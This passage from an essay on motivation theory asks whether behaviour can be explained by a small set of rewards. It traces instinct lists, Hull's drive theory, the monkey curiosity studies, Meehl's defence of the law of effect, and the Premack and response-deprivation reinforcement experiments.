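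So the same books can be counted as listing 5,759 instincts, 1,594 or 22, as Dunlap's comparison with a filing system would suggest. This is a problem for the demand for a small set of rewards, because if "small" refers to the number of headings, anyone can meet the demand by choosing broader headings, without improving the explanations.

Bernard wanted to keep the word "instinct" for definite inherited responses to definite stimuli. Ideally, researchers would trace the nerve pathway of each response, though he admitted nobody could yet do this for most behaviour. The resulting list of instincts might still have been long. He cited an estimate that crying alone has at least 47 groups of causes, and thought each would need its own inherited mechanism if crying is instinctive.

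In *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts?* (1924), McDougall called the campaign against instinct "reactionary and obscurantist". According to Kantor, in *The Problem of Instincts and Its Relation to Social Psychology*, McDougall held that nobody can observe an instinct and that it must remain a hypothesis. Kantor replied that a hypothesis needs some connection with the events it is supposed to explain, such as a mother's care of her child. McDougall's position is stronger than it sounds, since physicists also explain things by what they can't see, but he had little besides the behaviour itself from which to infer the instinct.

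He still lost the argument. Herrnstein, in a history of the dispute, writes that instinct quickly fell into disrepute and disuse in American psychology. The critics had made explaining behaviour by instincts look silly. In 1931 the psychologist Edwin Holt joked that a man who twiddles his thumbs has a thumb-twiddling instinct, and a man who doesn't has an instinct for not twiddling them. But the critics had not agreed on a replacement. Dunlap, who had started the controversy, looked back on it in *Instinct and Desire* and thought that the attackers had as little in common as the defenders.

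### Monkeys that worked for a view

Clark Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943) looked like an improvement. Hull began with about a dozen bodily needs, such as those for food, water, air, sleep and a tolerable temperature. A need produces a drive, and whatever reduces the drive reinforces what the animal has just done. In simplified form, his rule for how strongly an animal tends to respond was

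E = H × D,

where H is the strength of the habit and D the strength of the drive. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever well enough for H to be 0.8. If a day without food puts D at 50, its tendency to press is 40. If a meal cuts D to 5, the tendency falls to 4.

The experimenter can set how long the rat goes without food before it reaches the lever. This gave Hull a measure of the motive that was independent of the behaviour he was explaining, which McDougall lacked. Hull hoped to derive all other motives from the bodily ones through learning. For example, a child might come to value its mother's face because it sees her face whenever she feeds it.

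In 1950 Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer reported a result that is awkward for the view that a few basic rewards explain behaviour. For twelve days they put a mechanical puzzle, held together by parts such as a pin and a hook, in the cages of four rhesus monkeys. Four other monkeys had the same puzzle already taken apart. The first four learned to open it efficiently, although they got nothing for doing so. When the experimenters later put food inside, the monkeys did worse. In a related experiment Harlow tested two monkeys for ten hours, reassembling the puzzle every few minutes, and they kept taking it apart.

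Robert Butler (1953) shut monkeys in an opaque box with two small doors, each marked with a card of a different colour. If a monkey pushed the door with the correct colour, it opened and the monkey could look out at the laboratory for 30 seconds. The other door was locked. The monkeys learned which colour to push, and in later tests they kept pushing for hours. When Butler varied what they could see, they worked hardest for the sight of another monkey, then for a moving toy train, and less for a display of food or an empty chamber.

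Some drive theorists replied that monkeys like to see a laboratory because people there have fed them, which would make the view a secondary reward. That fits poorly with their preference for the train over the food. Hull's list included a need for activity after long inaction, which a caged monkey might well have. But pushing the wrong door took as much activity as pushing the right one, so this need can't explain why the monkeys learned the colours. Others suggested that exploring reduces anxiety, or that dull surroundings create a "boredom drive" which a new sight relieves.

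Some researchers added drives to the list. Harlow proposed a manipulation drive, and Kay Montgomery, who found that rats would choose the arm of a maze that led to more maze, proposed an exploratory drive. In *Motivation Reconsidered* (1959), Robert White objected that these lacked most of the features of a drive in Hull's sense. No shortage in the body's tissues sets off exploration, no single act ends it as eating ends hunger, and animals often seem to seek excitement rather than try to reduce it.

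White proposed replacing the new drives with a single motive to deal effectively with one's surroundings. He called its aim *competence* and thought the motive lay behind a monkey's puzzle-solving and much of a baby's play. This shortened the list again, but most healthy activity deals effectively with something, so the motive could easily become as broad as Dunlap's reproductive instinct.

Saying that a monkey opens a window because it has a window-opening drive only renames what the monkey did. Psychologists named the "curiosity drive" after seeing the behaviour too, but tests later supported the claim that new sights reinforce behaviour, while nobody had a comparable test for the instinct about one's own apples. Butler used the view as a reward to teach monkeys an arbitrary task, telling two colours apart, which they could easily have failed to learn. In a study published in 1957, he also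 found that monkeys opened the window more often after a few hours without a view, up to a point, much as they eat more after a few hours without food.

A rule against adding rewards would have left Hull's list short but wrong, and would have encouraged his followers to use hunger and fear to explain behaviour that had little to do with either.

### How much freedom each reward adds

Keeping the set of rewards small still matters, and in a simple case we can calculate how much. Suppose a woman chooses between two drinks every evening. The drinks vary, so the first is sweeter on some evenings and the second is warmer or more familiar on others. A theorist measures these differences and gives each feature a strength, positive if she likes it and negative if she dislikes it. He predicts that she will take the drink with the higher total. He has to use the same strengths every evening, but he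 may choose them after seeing what she drank.

Provided that the features vary independently enough, a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of the 32 five-evening sequences that the theorist can fit:

| Rewards with adjustable strengths | Sequences he can fit, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 32 |

Each reward he adds lets him fit more sequences, and with five he can fit any sequence of five evenings, which is the best argument for demanding a small set. But five rewards are too many only because there were five evenings. Over 20 evenings, the same five rewards fit 10,072 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, just under 1 per cent. In general, a theorist with n adjustable reward strengths can fit every possible pattern of n choices, half the patterns of 2n choices, and a tiny fraction of the patterns when there are many more than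 2n choices. So whether a list of rewards is small depends on how much behaviour it has to account for.

The calculation assumes that the strengths stay fixed. If they can vary from night to night, even two rewards, such as novelty and familiarity, can explain any sequence of drinks. Every evening the woman either repeats the previous evening's drink or changes it, and the theorist can say that the matching reward was stronger that night. Many lists of instincts contained pairs like this. A psychologist who listed both a herd instinct and an instinct for solitude could explain a man's evening whether he spent it at a party or alone.

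Adding a reward can also make an apparent mistake count as a success. In *Reward Function Design*, an essay about which rewards might make an artificial agent considerate, Byrnes retells the case of a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then a cent to swap it back, and so on. He is wasting money if he cares only about which pizza he eats, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. The second account may be true, but a theorist who adds such a reward whenever someone seems to behave foolishly can never conclude that anyone has made a mistake.

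The other advantage of a short list is that evidence from one activity can bear on another. Suppose a woman pays £6 for a taxi that saves her twenty minutes. If only time and money matter to her, an hour is worth at least £18 to her, so she should be willing to pay £10 to skip an hour's queue. If she refuses, the theorist has made a mistake somewhere. A theorist who posited a separate reward for riding in taxis would have learned nothing about queues from the taxi ride, so her refusal wouldn't count against his theory.

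### Blaming the price and never the taste

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed a rule for explaining behaviour: treat tastes as stable over time and much the same from person to person, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. They thought that economists usually appeal to a change of taste because they have run out of other explanations.

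Stigler and Becker argued that the rule holds even though some people love opera and others can't bear it. In their account, people want musical enjoyment rather than opera tickets themselves, and they produce it from time, tickets and what they have learned by listening before. Suppose an hour of music gives a beginner 1 unit of enjoyment and an experienced listener 4, and that each values an hour of their time at £20. A unit then costs the beginner £20 and the experienced listener £5, although both have the same taste for enjoyment.

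This explanation gives a reason why people often come to like music more as they hear more of it, and one can check how much they have heard. It also uses the same reward for different activities. If the listener's wage rises, each hour she spends on music, cooking or chess costs her more in lost earnings, so the theorist can't adjust the explanation of one activity without affecting the others.

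But nobody can observe the price of a unit of enjoyment, which here is the listening time it takes, so a theorist can adjust the price to fit the behaviour as easily as he could adjust a taste. Suppose a beginner wants 2 units a week and needs two hours of listening to get them. An experienced listener gets 8 units from two hours, so she will listen for longer than the beginner only if she wants more than 8 at the lower price. If she does, the theorist can say that the lower price greatly increased her demand. If she listens for only an hour, he can say that she had enough enjoyment by then. He can explain either result while assuming that both listeners have the same taste.

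Stigler and Becker's rule excludes the laziest explanations. To exclude more, an economist has to specify in advance how demand responds to price, or measure what people have learned without relying on how much they later listen to music.

### Three needs, sixteen desires, a thousand shards

Psychologists still disagree about how many basic motives there are, partly because they are counting different things.

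In self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan propose three psychological needs: autonomy (feeling that one's actions are one's own), competence (an idea that comes from White) and relatedness (being close to other people). They claim that people who go without these do badly, even if they say they don't mind. That claim is testable, but it is about well-being, and it leaves out hunger, fear and sex. The list is short partly because Deci and Ryan never meant it to cover all behaviour.

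Steven Reiss arrived at sixteen basic desires, among them power, curiosity, status, order, vengeance and saving. He gave thousands of people questionnaires about what they wanted, and used a statistical method called factor analysis to group items that people tended to rate alike. His first version had fifteen groups, and he added saving later. Factor analysis can group only the items included in the questionnaire. It also works from differences between people, so it would miss a basic desire that everyone had to the same degree, such as the wish to breathe, which isn't one of the sixteen.

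Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argue that at least some rewards must be unlearned, because an animal cannot work out what to value just from the light and sound that reach it. The same individual can matter in different ways to different animals. One animal may look after a baby that another would eat, and a man may be one woman's husband and another's father. Experience can add to what an animal values, but only if the animal already values something. They think the existence of this core set is beyond sensible dispute, and that the question is how large it is.

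They think the number of basic rewards is large. By their test, two areas of life need separate motives if the standards an animal uses in them couldn't have developed from the same core. They ask the reader to imagine a program that chooses food for its kindness, or friends for their flavour and the calories in their flesh. Food, mates, dangers, children and status all seem to need different standards.

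Different standards can sometimes be learned from the same reward. A shopkeeper judges apples by their freshness and assistants by their honesty, and she may have learned both standards from the single aim of making a profit. But she could learn them only because bad apples and dishonest assistants both reduced her profit. Tooby and colleagues must therefore also claim that animals have no such common measure, and evolution gives a reason to believe this.

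Yudkowsky (2007), in *Thou Art Godshatter*, explains why animals don't simply want to reproduce. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of an animal's genes, and he agrees that a creature that wanted only that is possible in principle. It would eat because it had worked out that starving creatures don't reproduce. But an animal that eats sugary fruit in autumn may store the fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer, and it can't learn in autumn from what happens next summer. It can learn from an immediate reward for eating sugar. Animals therefore evolved many rewards of this kind, each of which tended to go with reproduction. When humans became able to plan ahead, they planned how to get those rewards. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire", and this is why people can want sex and sweets without wanting more descendants.

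"A thousand" is a figure of speech, and Yudkowsky names only about a dozen. His argument does show why our rewards needn't be reducible to one, even if they share an origin. Natural selection can explain both the taste for sugar and the love of children, but these are separate rewards because sugar can't replace a child.

Tooby and colleagues also point to fears. Children in American cities often fear snakes, spiders and the dark, and rarely fear cars, stoves or stairs, which are far more likely to hurt them. If avoiding pain were the only relevant reward, we would expect the reverse. This isn't conclusive, because children hear frightening stories about snakes and few about stairs. But it is the right sort of evidence, because it shows that a list of rewards can be too short as well as too long. A theory with too few rewards predicts that people will learn things they don't actually learn.

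Byrnes's view lies in between. He thinks the brain has built-in rewards that make pain bad and eating when hungry good, along with several social drives. One of these, which he calls Approval Reward, comes from the approval of people one likes or admires. He treats it as one of the main explanations of behaviour, morality and institutions, but he doesn't try to derive hunger from it. In his view, the list of basic rewards is fairly short, and most of the variety in what people want comes from what they learn about getting those rewards.

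Together, these positions make it unlikely that only three or four rewards account for most of what people do. A list of a few dozen unlearned rewards seems compatible with the evidence, but nobody has produced one that other researchers accept, or shown that such a list is complete. Whether a few dozen is few enough to meet the demand for a small set depends on how much behaviour there is to test the list on.

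### Tests for admitting a motive

If nobody can say in advance how long the list should be, one can at least set conditions for joining it. Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary did this in *The Need to Belong* (1995). They said that a fundamental motive should

- operate in all but adverse conditions;
- affect how people feel;
- direct how they think;
- lead to ill effects when people can't satisfy it;
- make people pursue it, stop when they have had enough, and accept substitutes;
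- apply to everyone;
- not derive from some other motive;
- affect many kinds of behaviour; and
- have effects that go beyond immediate psychological functioning.

A retrofitter could make almost any motive meet some of these conditions. Holt's thumb-twiddler pursues his goal, and a vague enough motive affects every kind of behaviour. Other conditions are harder to meet. If people have a need to belong, those with plenty of close friends should put less effort into making new ones, and someone who loses a friend should be able to find some comfort in another. Lonely people should have measurably worse health. Baumeister and Leary reviewed evidence of these kinds and concluded that the need to belong meets the conditions.

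Drive theorists would have appealed to the condition that a motive must not derive from another, since they could say that babies learn to love whoever feeds them. Harlow tested this in 1958 by giving infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The infants spent most of the day on the cloth mother even when only the wire one gave milk. This is good evidence that, at least in monkeys, contact isn't a secondary reward based on food.

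Any number of motives can pass the tests, and failing some of them doesn't make an explanation false. The widower's pleasure in his bench could still explain his Sunday walks, even though it doesn't apply to everyone or affect many kinds of behaviour. Someone can use the tests to decide which motives are basic without using them to decide which explanations to accept.

### Status against fifty small rewards

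People who want to explain nearly all behaviour with one reward usually choose status. In 2015 Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed the evidence on whether the desire for status is a fundamental motive, using conditions similar to Baumeister and Leary's, and concluded that it is. Their review gives good reason to count status as a basic reward, but doesn't show that it could be the only one.

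A theorist who explains a man's choices by status can explain any choice he makes, if the theorist doesn't have to say in advance whose esteem the man wants. In one of Byrnes's examples, a man whose friends like baggy jeans feels proud to wear them, and proud again when he mocks a stranger in skinny ones. If the man wore skinny jeans himself, the theorist could name a different audience. That audience may not even be present, since Byrnes thinks people also get a faint reward from imagining approval, perhaps 10,000 times a day and often without noticing. His figure is a guess, and he may be right that the habit is common, but it lets the theorist appeal to any audience the man might imagine.

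The second theorist has fifty narrow rewards, each with a trigger she can measure without watching what the man chooses. She can test a drink for sugar, take the temperature of a room, count the people in it and find out whether he has met them before. She may set the strengths of the rewards to fit what he did, but each strength has to stay the same across all his choices.

With fifty adjustable strengths, she can fit any pattern over the first 50 choices, so her account is no better than the status theorist's at that point. After 100 choices she can fit about half of the possible patterns. After 200 she can fit fewer than one in a billion, so if her account still works, it has passed a severe test. The status theorist's list is a fiftieth as long as hers, but he can fit every pattern, however many choices there are, because he picks a new audience each time, so more evidence will never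 count against his account.

The comparison depends on her keeping to the rules. If she lets the value of sugar change with the man's mood, and has no measure of his mood, she gains a new adjustment with every choice and is no better off than her rival. This is easier to do unnoticed with a long list of rewards, which is a practical reason to distrust long lists. She also has to measure fifty triggers, and she needs far more than fifty choices before her results should impress anyone, so fifty adjustable rewards are useless for explaining a man who has made only ten.

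The status theorist can improve his account without adding more rewards. He can specify beforehand that only the man's friends count, and ask them how much they would respect him for taking each option. This gives status a measurable trigger too. If he also commits to the claim that the man seeks his friends' respect, he allows only one of the possible patterns, which is a bolder prediction than fifty rewards could make. The friends' opinions about clothes may also help predict which job the man takes, whereas information about sugar will not.

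The theorist would almost certainly be wrong about some of the 200 choices. For example, on a cold night alone at home, the man puts on a jumper that his friends think is hideous. The theorist could explain this by bringing in an imaginary admirer of the jumper, or by adding warmth to his list of rewards. Adding warmth gives him two rewards instead of one, but he can measure warmth with a thermometer.

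## Reinforcers found in one situation and used to predict another

A father notices that his daughter tidies her room more often once he starts giving her stickers for it. If he says that she tidies for the stickers, he has only restated what he saw. He can test whether stickers motivate her generally by offering them for piano practice too. If she practises no more than before, they don't, and he can find this out without listing everything else she might want.

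According to premise 3 of the argument, only a small set of simple, general rewards limits a theorist enough. The father uses a rival method. He identifies a reward in one situation and uses it to predict behaviour in another. Psychologists developed this method to answer the complaint that one of their basic laws was circular.

### The law of effect

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes with food outside. The cats could open the boxes by pulling a loop or pressing a lever, and with practice they got out faster. From experiments like these he arrived at the *law of effect*: when an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses that bring it satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, other things being equal, so it is more likely to repeat them when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and the greater the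 satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

Thorndike didn't want the law of effect to depend on what a cat feels, so he defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain and keep. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, warned that this made the law look circular. A critic could reword it as "The animal does what it does because it does it". Postman thought the parody probably a little unfair, but saw a real danger behind it. Experimenters can usually tell whether something satisfies an animal only by seeing whether the animal learns from it, and they can't then use the satisfaction to explain the learning. Thorndike and his colleagues had made no serious attempt to check their rewards in any other way. They had assumed that people found it satisfying to hear the word "right" or to win a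 little money.

Thorndike's definition suggests a way to identify a reward before using it to teach an animal anything. An experimenter could leave a rat alone with sunflower seeds and see whether it approaches them and keeps eating. The law would then predict that animals can also be taught with whatever they seek out, which could be false. The psychologist Ernest Hilgard defended Thorndike along these lines in 1948. Two years later, Meehl went further in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, arguing that the law has factual content even if psychologists define a reinforcer by its effect on learning.

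### A Martian watches a rat

Meehl separates two meanings of "circular". A definition is circular if it uses words that people can define only with the word being defined. "A reinforcer is a stimulus that strengthens the responses just before it" is not circular in this sense, because one can count how often a rat turns right without knowing anything about reinforcement. A proof is circular if its conclusion is among its assumptions. Meehl knew of no responsible theorist who had tried to prove the law of effect that way. People on both sides of the dispute were running experiments to settle it, which they would hardly have done if the law were true by definition.

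He admits that something still seems wrong. Whenever an animal acts, something changes, even if only the feeling in its muscles. If the act becomes more frequent, a theorist can always call one of those changes the reinforcer, so the law can't be proved wrong when it is used this way.

Meehl considers three ways to define reinforcers without mentioning learning, which might avoid the problem. Defining them by pleasure leaves out animals, which can't report any, and people's unconscious motives. Defining them by their physical properties can't work as a starting point, because nobody knows what seeds, water and a mate have in common, and finding out would require examining things already known to reinforce. Hull's idea that reinforcers reduce a bodily drive would work if anyone could say what happens in the body in each case, but nobody could, even for hunger.

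So Meehl returns to behaviour and imagines a bright Martian, with no needs or pleasures except perhaps curiosity, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after a number of trials it nearly always turns right. The Martian notes everything that happens when the rat turns right and not when it turns left. The rat twists its body to the right and ends up nearer a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo on the other side of the campus. It also enters a wooden box with knots in the wood and finds a cup of sunflower seeds.

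The Martian then changes the colour of the wall or the direction of the maze for other rats, and it makes no difference. The rats come to prefer whichever side has the seeds, and they develop no preference if the Martian removes the seeds without replacing them. A theorist who merely wanted something to call the reinforcer might have chosen the green wall, and these experiments would have shown him wrong.

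Even seeds sometimes fail to maintain a rat's preference. On those days the rat often doesn't eat the seeds either, and the Martian discovers that the time since the rat last ate best predicts both. Its law therefore includes hunger. If a rat hasn't eaten for, say, 23 hours, and seeds follow its right turns in this maze, it will turn right more often. Meehl calls this a *situational* law because it concerns one response in one setting.

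### From one response to all the others

The Martian next tries the seeds with other responses. It finds that hungry rats will press levers, pull chains, roll marbles and gnaw through paper to get them, and concludes that seeds strengthen every response a rat can learn. This law is *trans-situational*, so anyone who accepts it can use results from a maze to predict that seeds will also strengthen lever pressing.

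The words "can learn" need a careful definition, since a theorist could dismiss every failure by declaring the response unlearnable. Meehl calls a response learnable if experience of any sort has been able to strengthen it, and leaves reinforcement out of the definition. He says a response might not be learnable because the animal cannot perceive the relevant difference, because the response is too complicated for its species, or because a stronger response gets in the way. For example, it would be almost impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry a piece of fresh liver across a room, leave it in a box and come back to be fed.

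A defender of the law could abuse that last exception by inventing a competing response whenever an experiment failed. The cat example is fair because anyone would know beforehand that hungry cats eat liver.

If water, mates and other reinforcers also work for many responses, the Martian can generalise again. Meehl gives two further laws, and all four could turn out to be false.

| Law | Claim | What would count against it |
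|---|---|---|
| Situational | Seeds strengthen a hungry rat's right turns in this maze | Hungry rats find seeds after right turns and turn right no more often |
| Trans-situational | Seeds strengthen every response a rat can learn | Rats learn some response in another way but won't learn it for seeds |
| Weak Law of Effect | Every reinforcer is trans-situational | Any reinforcer strengthens one response but fails with another learnable one |
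| Strong Law of Effect | All learning requires a trans-situational reinforcer | Animals learn when no such reinforcer is present, or learn just as well once it is taken away |

Meehl thought an occasional failure of the Weak Law would do little harm. Psychologists could list the exceptions and look for a pattern in them. The Strong Law is much bolder, and he calls it a "rash inductive leap".

The Strong Law is also harder to refute than the table suggests. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett let hungry rats wander through a maze for several days with no food at the end. They made many errors, but when he added food their errors dropped sharply, which looks as if they had already learned the way without reinforcement. Meehl points out that the drop came after the food, so the result is consistent with the Strong Law as he states it. A defender could add that a weak reinforcer early on makes an animal learn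 faster from a strong one later. Meehl concedes that as long as the law doesn't mention amounts and times, it would be difficult to design an experiment that could refute it. Of his laws, the Strong Law is the closest to the claim that animals do everything for a reward, and it is also the one he has most trouble making testable.

### Reinforcers that nobody noticed

If a rat learns something without getting food, water or any other usual reward, a defender of the Strong Law will probably say that some secondary reinforcer was present. That sounds like another case of adding a reward to the list whenever someone observes a new behaviour.

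Meehl defends the move provided the theorist makes two further claims. The first is that some change followed the response. The second is that the animal had earlier met that change together with something already known to be a reinforcer in a variety of situations. For example, if a rat presses a lever that only sounds a buzzer, the theorist might say that the buzzer used to sound at mealtimes. One can check this against the rat's history, or raise another rat that never hears the buzzer at meals and see whether it presses the lever too.

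This condition excludes some explanations. Meehl reports a preliminary finding by his colleague Wilse Webb, who noticed that the click of an empty food dispenser strengthened the behaviour of rats that had never had a chance to connect the click with food, so secondary reinforcement can't explain the effect. Meehl suggests that an animal kept in a very monotonous box may find almost any mild change reinforcing. If so, a dim light should work about as well as a click, and neither should have much effect in a box that already offers plenty to see and hear. He jokes that the rat may be "bored" and admits that the idea would be hard to make precise, but thinks experiments could still confirm it.

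He compares *reinforcer* with *force*. If a physicist defines force as whatever accelerates a mass, no observation can show a mass accelerating without a force. At a séance where glasses floated through the air, a physicist who had ruled out trickery would probably keep the definition and conclude that an unknown kind of force was acting. But physicists can't tell from the definition where forces occur. Ørsted had to discover that a wire carrying a current deflects a compass needle, and Ampère that two such wires attract or repel each other. In the same way, experimenters have to discover which things are reinforcers, for which animals and under what conditions.

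The comparison with physics makes psychology look somewhat better than it is. Physicists need only a few kinds of force, and can calculate the strength of each before anything moves. A physicist who saw glasses float every day and announced a new force each time would be in the same position as the psychologists who kept naming new instincts. Meehl expects psychologists to need a vast number of special laws, more like chemists' laws about which substances dissolve in which liquids. He also accepts that psychologists are worse off than other scientists, because species, individuals and life histories all differ.

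### Does a reinforcer have to be general?

Meehl requires rewards to be general, as the small-set demand does, but he doesn't require them to be few. He mentions sunflower seeds, bran mash, water, mates, clicks and the switching off of a light. A list of a thousand reinforcers would satisfy him as long as each strengthened many different responses.

He may not even need generality. He had already answered the charge of circularity when the Martian found its first law. Suppose sunflower seeds strengthened right turns in one maze and affected nothing else. The claim "The rat turns right because of the seeds" could still be false. It would also predict what tomorrow's rats will do in the maze, and that they will stop preferring the right if someone removes the seeds. This is an ordinary explanation that brings one case under a law, and if it were circular, most explanations in science would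 be too.

A reinforcer's generality saves work, because an experimenter with a new species or apparatus can start with food, which works for nearly every response. Meehl remarks that if a rat fails to learn for food, almost no psychologist wonders what is wrong with the food. He also thinks it a great deal to know that harmless substances containing sugar will reinforce organisms "from rat to man", even if nobody has yet tried most of these substances in a learning experiment.

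A theorist can also use a reward that explains only one habit of one man to predict what that man will do in a new situation. Suppose the council moves the widower's bench from the far side of a park to the near side. A theorist who says he walks to the bench for the pleasure of sitting on it should expect him to walk to its new location. If he keeps walking to the patch of grass where it used to stand, he valued the spot or the walk, not the bench. The theorist's prediction could turn out to be false, even though he doesn't claim that benches reward anyone else.

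Saying that the rat learned because of the seeds doesn't explain how seeds change a rat's brain. Meehl grants this, and compares it with saying that a patient fell ill because of the tuberculosis bacterium, or that a door keeps closing because there is a spring on the other side. Each explanation leaves out most of the mechanism, but each could be wrong and gives the listener information they might not have known.

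### Sweets and pinball

Experiments refuted the Weak Law by showing that a reinforcer can work in one situation and fail in another, so the father cannot assume that stickers will be a reward in every situation. The same experiments led to a different way of predicting what will reinforce a given behaviour.

In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, Premack (1959) proposed that if an individual has free access to two activities and does one more than the other, the chance to do the more frequent activity will reinforce the less frequent one. He called this a generalisation, not a theory, and admitted that it rested on few cases, but it concerned measurable things. The experimenter first measures how often the individual does each activity under free access (the *baseline*), then imposes a requirement such as "play before you eat".

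Under the rule, reinforcers are activities, not objects. Killeen (2014), in *Pavlov + Skinner = Premack*, writes that eating reinforces a pigeon's pecking, and the grain itself does not. He makes the same point with detective stories. Telling readers that the butler did it would ruin the story for them, but if they read only to learn who did it, they would be grateful for the time saved.

Testing the rule requires subjects who prefer another activity to eating. Starved rats are unsuitable because they do almost nothing but eat when they can. Premack, in *Reward and Punishment versus Freedom*, explains that middle-class children were ideal subjects in 1958, since they were seldom hungry and found a pinball machine far more attractive than food. He let the children eat sweets and play pinball freely, then made one activity depend on the other. Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner (1967), in *What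 Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement*, report that children who had spent more of the free period eating played more pinball to get sweets, but didn't eat more sweets to get pinball. The reverse was true of children who had preferred pinball, who ate more sweets for the chance to play.

Whether sweets or pinball worked as a reward depended on the child, and the baseline showed which it would be before anyone made a rule. A fixed list of rewards that included one but not the other could not explain this.

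Premack also reversed the relation within the same animals. By changing the conditions, he made rats more inclined to run in a wheel at one time and to drink at another. They drank more in order to run in the first case, and ran more in order to drink in the second. A defender of the Weak Law could accept this result, because Meehl had always included the animal's recent deprivation in his laws. A result with monkeys is harder to reconcile with the law. The chance to handle one object reinforced some of a monkey's activities but not the ones the monkey already did more often. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, cite this as evidence that reinforcers are not reliably trans-situational.

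### When reading reinforces drawing

William Timberlake and James Allison showed in 1974 that the more frequent activity isn't always the reward. Suppose a child with a free afternoon draws for 30 minutes and reads for 10. Under Premack's rule, drawing can reinforce her reading, but not the reverse.

Her mother now requires 8 minutes of drawing for each minute of reading. If the child draws for 30 minutes as usual, she earns only 3.75 minutes of reading. She would have to draw for 80 minutes to read for her usual 10. Timberlake and Allison predict that she will draw for more than 30 minutes, even though she usually reads less than she draws. She may well stop short of 80, because drawing for that long would leave less time for other things she likes.

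Their *response-deprivation condition* says when the required activity should increase:

I/C > O(i)/O(c).

I is the amount of the required activity that the individual must do to get an amount C of the other one. O(i) and O(c) are the amounts of each that the individual does when both are freely available. The child's baseline ratio is 30/10 = 3, and her mother's rule sets I/C at 8, so the condition holds. If her mother asked for only 2 minutes of drawing per minute of reading, 30 minutes of drawing would earn 15 minutes of reading, which is more than the child wants, so her drawing shouldn't rise. If her mother also made her read for all 15 minutes, drawing should fall, because it would lead to unwanted reading. If the rule set the ratio at exactly 3, the child could carry on as before.

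The condition explains why Premack's rule had worked. He usually exchanged the two activities one for one, which makes I/C equal to 1. The condition then holds whenever O(i) is smaller than O(c), that is, whenever the reward is the more frequent activity. At other rates of exchange, his rule can wrongly predict that a reward will work or that it won't. Suppose the mother wants the child to read more and offers 6 minutes of drawing for each minute of reading. The child's usual 10 minutes of reading will earn an hour of drawing, twice as much as she wants, so she has no reason to read more, even though she prefers drawing.

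Killeen thinks Premack's rule holds if "more frequent" means more probable in the current situation, since a child who has had too little reading becomes keener to read. This may be right, but the revised rule can predict her behaviour only if someone can measure her keenness before seeing how much she draws. The response-deprivation condition uses the baseline and the rate of exchange, which are both known in advance. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan argue that revised versions of Premack's rule either predict wrongly or restate this condition.

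### Students with a wheel and a bar

Eisenberger and colleagues tested essentially the same condition seven years before Timberlake and Allison published theirs. They sat 39 college students, one at a time, in front of a metal bar and a wheel with a handle. For five minutes the students could turn the wheel, press the bar or do nothing. For the next five minutes the wheel was locked, and each press of the bar freed it for ten seconds.

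In the free period 36 of the students had spent more time on the wheel than on the bar, so by Premack's rule all of them should have pressed the bar more to get at the wheel. Of the 18 who had pressed it least, 14 did, compared with only 7 of the 18 who had pressed it most. The other 11 probably had no need to, because thirty evenly spaced presses kept the wheel available for the full five minutes. Someone who liked pressing the bar could go on as before and still have the wheel for about as long as she wanted.

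The researchers then reversed the arrangement with 27 new students, who had to make ten full turns of the wheel for each press of the bar. For 21 of them, the wheel had been the more frequent activity, and their usual amount of turning would have earned fewer presses than they had made in the free period. Premack's rule implied that these 21 wouldn't turn the wheel more than before, while the response-deprivation condition implied that they would. Sixteen of them did, and the median amount of turning rose from the equivalent of about 40 full turns to about 87.

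To test whether these students turned the wheel more because they had fewer other things to do, the researchers forbade another group to press the bar at all in the second period. Eight students in this group met the same baseline condition, and all eight turned the wheel less than before.

In a final experiment, 25 high-school students could first use a knob and a lever freely. Then ten movements of the knob were needed to unlock the lever once, though nobody told the students this. Twelve students had stopped touching the lever by the second half of the free period, and 11 of them used the knob less once the lever was locked. The researchers set aside these twelve and one other student, who had preferred the lever to the knob. Of the remaining 12, ten used the knob more, and the median rose from 40.5 movements to 160. Ten of these students had a last period in which both devices were free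 again, and seven still used the knob more than they had at first, with a median of 132.

The groups were fairly small and the tasks very dull, and an alternative explanation remains. A student who discovers that ten turns of a knob unlock a lever may keep turning because the rule is interesting as a small puzzle. Comparison with the students who had lost interest in the lever can't rule this out, since most of them barely touched the apparatus and had little chance of discovering the rule. But the researchers predicted from each student's free period who would respond, and they were mostly right, using as the reward an activity that no theorist would have put on a list of basic rewards.

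Children have behaved in a similar way at school. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan describe a study by Edward Konarski and colleagues in which some grade-school children spent far more of their free time colouring than doing simple arithmetic. When the researchers restricted arithmetic and let the children earn it by colouring, they coloured more. In a later study with special-education students, Konarski's group made arithmetic and writing each reinforce the other, just by changing how much of one activity earned how much of the other.

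### What a baseline can't tell

Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan recommend this approach but acknowledge that it sometimes predicts reinforcement that doesn't occur, and that behaviour sometimes changes when the approach predicts it won't. One common reason is that people find a substitute. If a woman has to sew more before she is allowed to read novels, she might read history books instead and sew no more than usual. A theorist who considers the history books only after she fails to sew more is retrofitting again, so theorists need to find out beforehand what else she would be content to read.

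There are limits in time too. Rats don't seem to keep track of shortfalls over periods much longer than 16 minutes, and they may mind missing a drink more than missing a run. Rewarding people for an activity sometimes changes how much of it they do later when they can do it freely, so the old baseline no longer applies. Even a good baseline holds only for the circumstances in which it was measured, so a toy that works as a reward for a child on Monday may not work on Tuesday.

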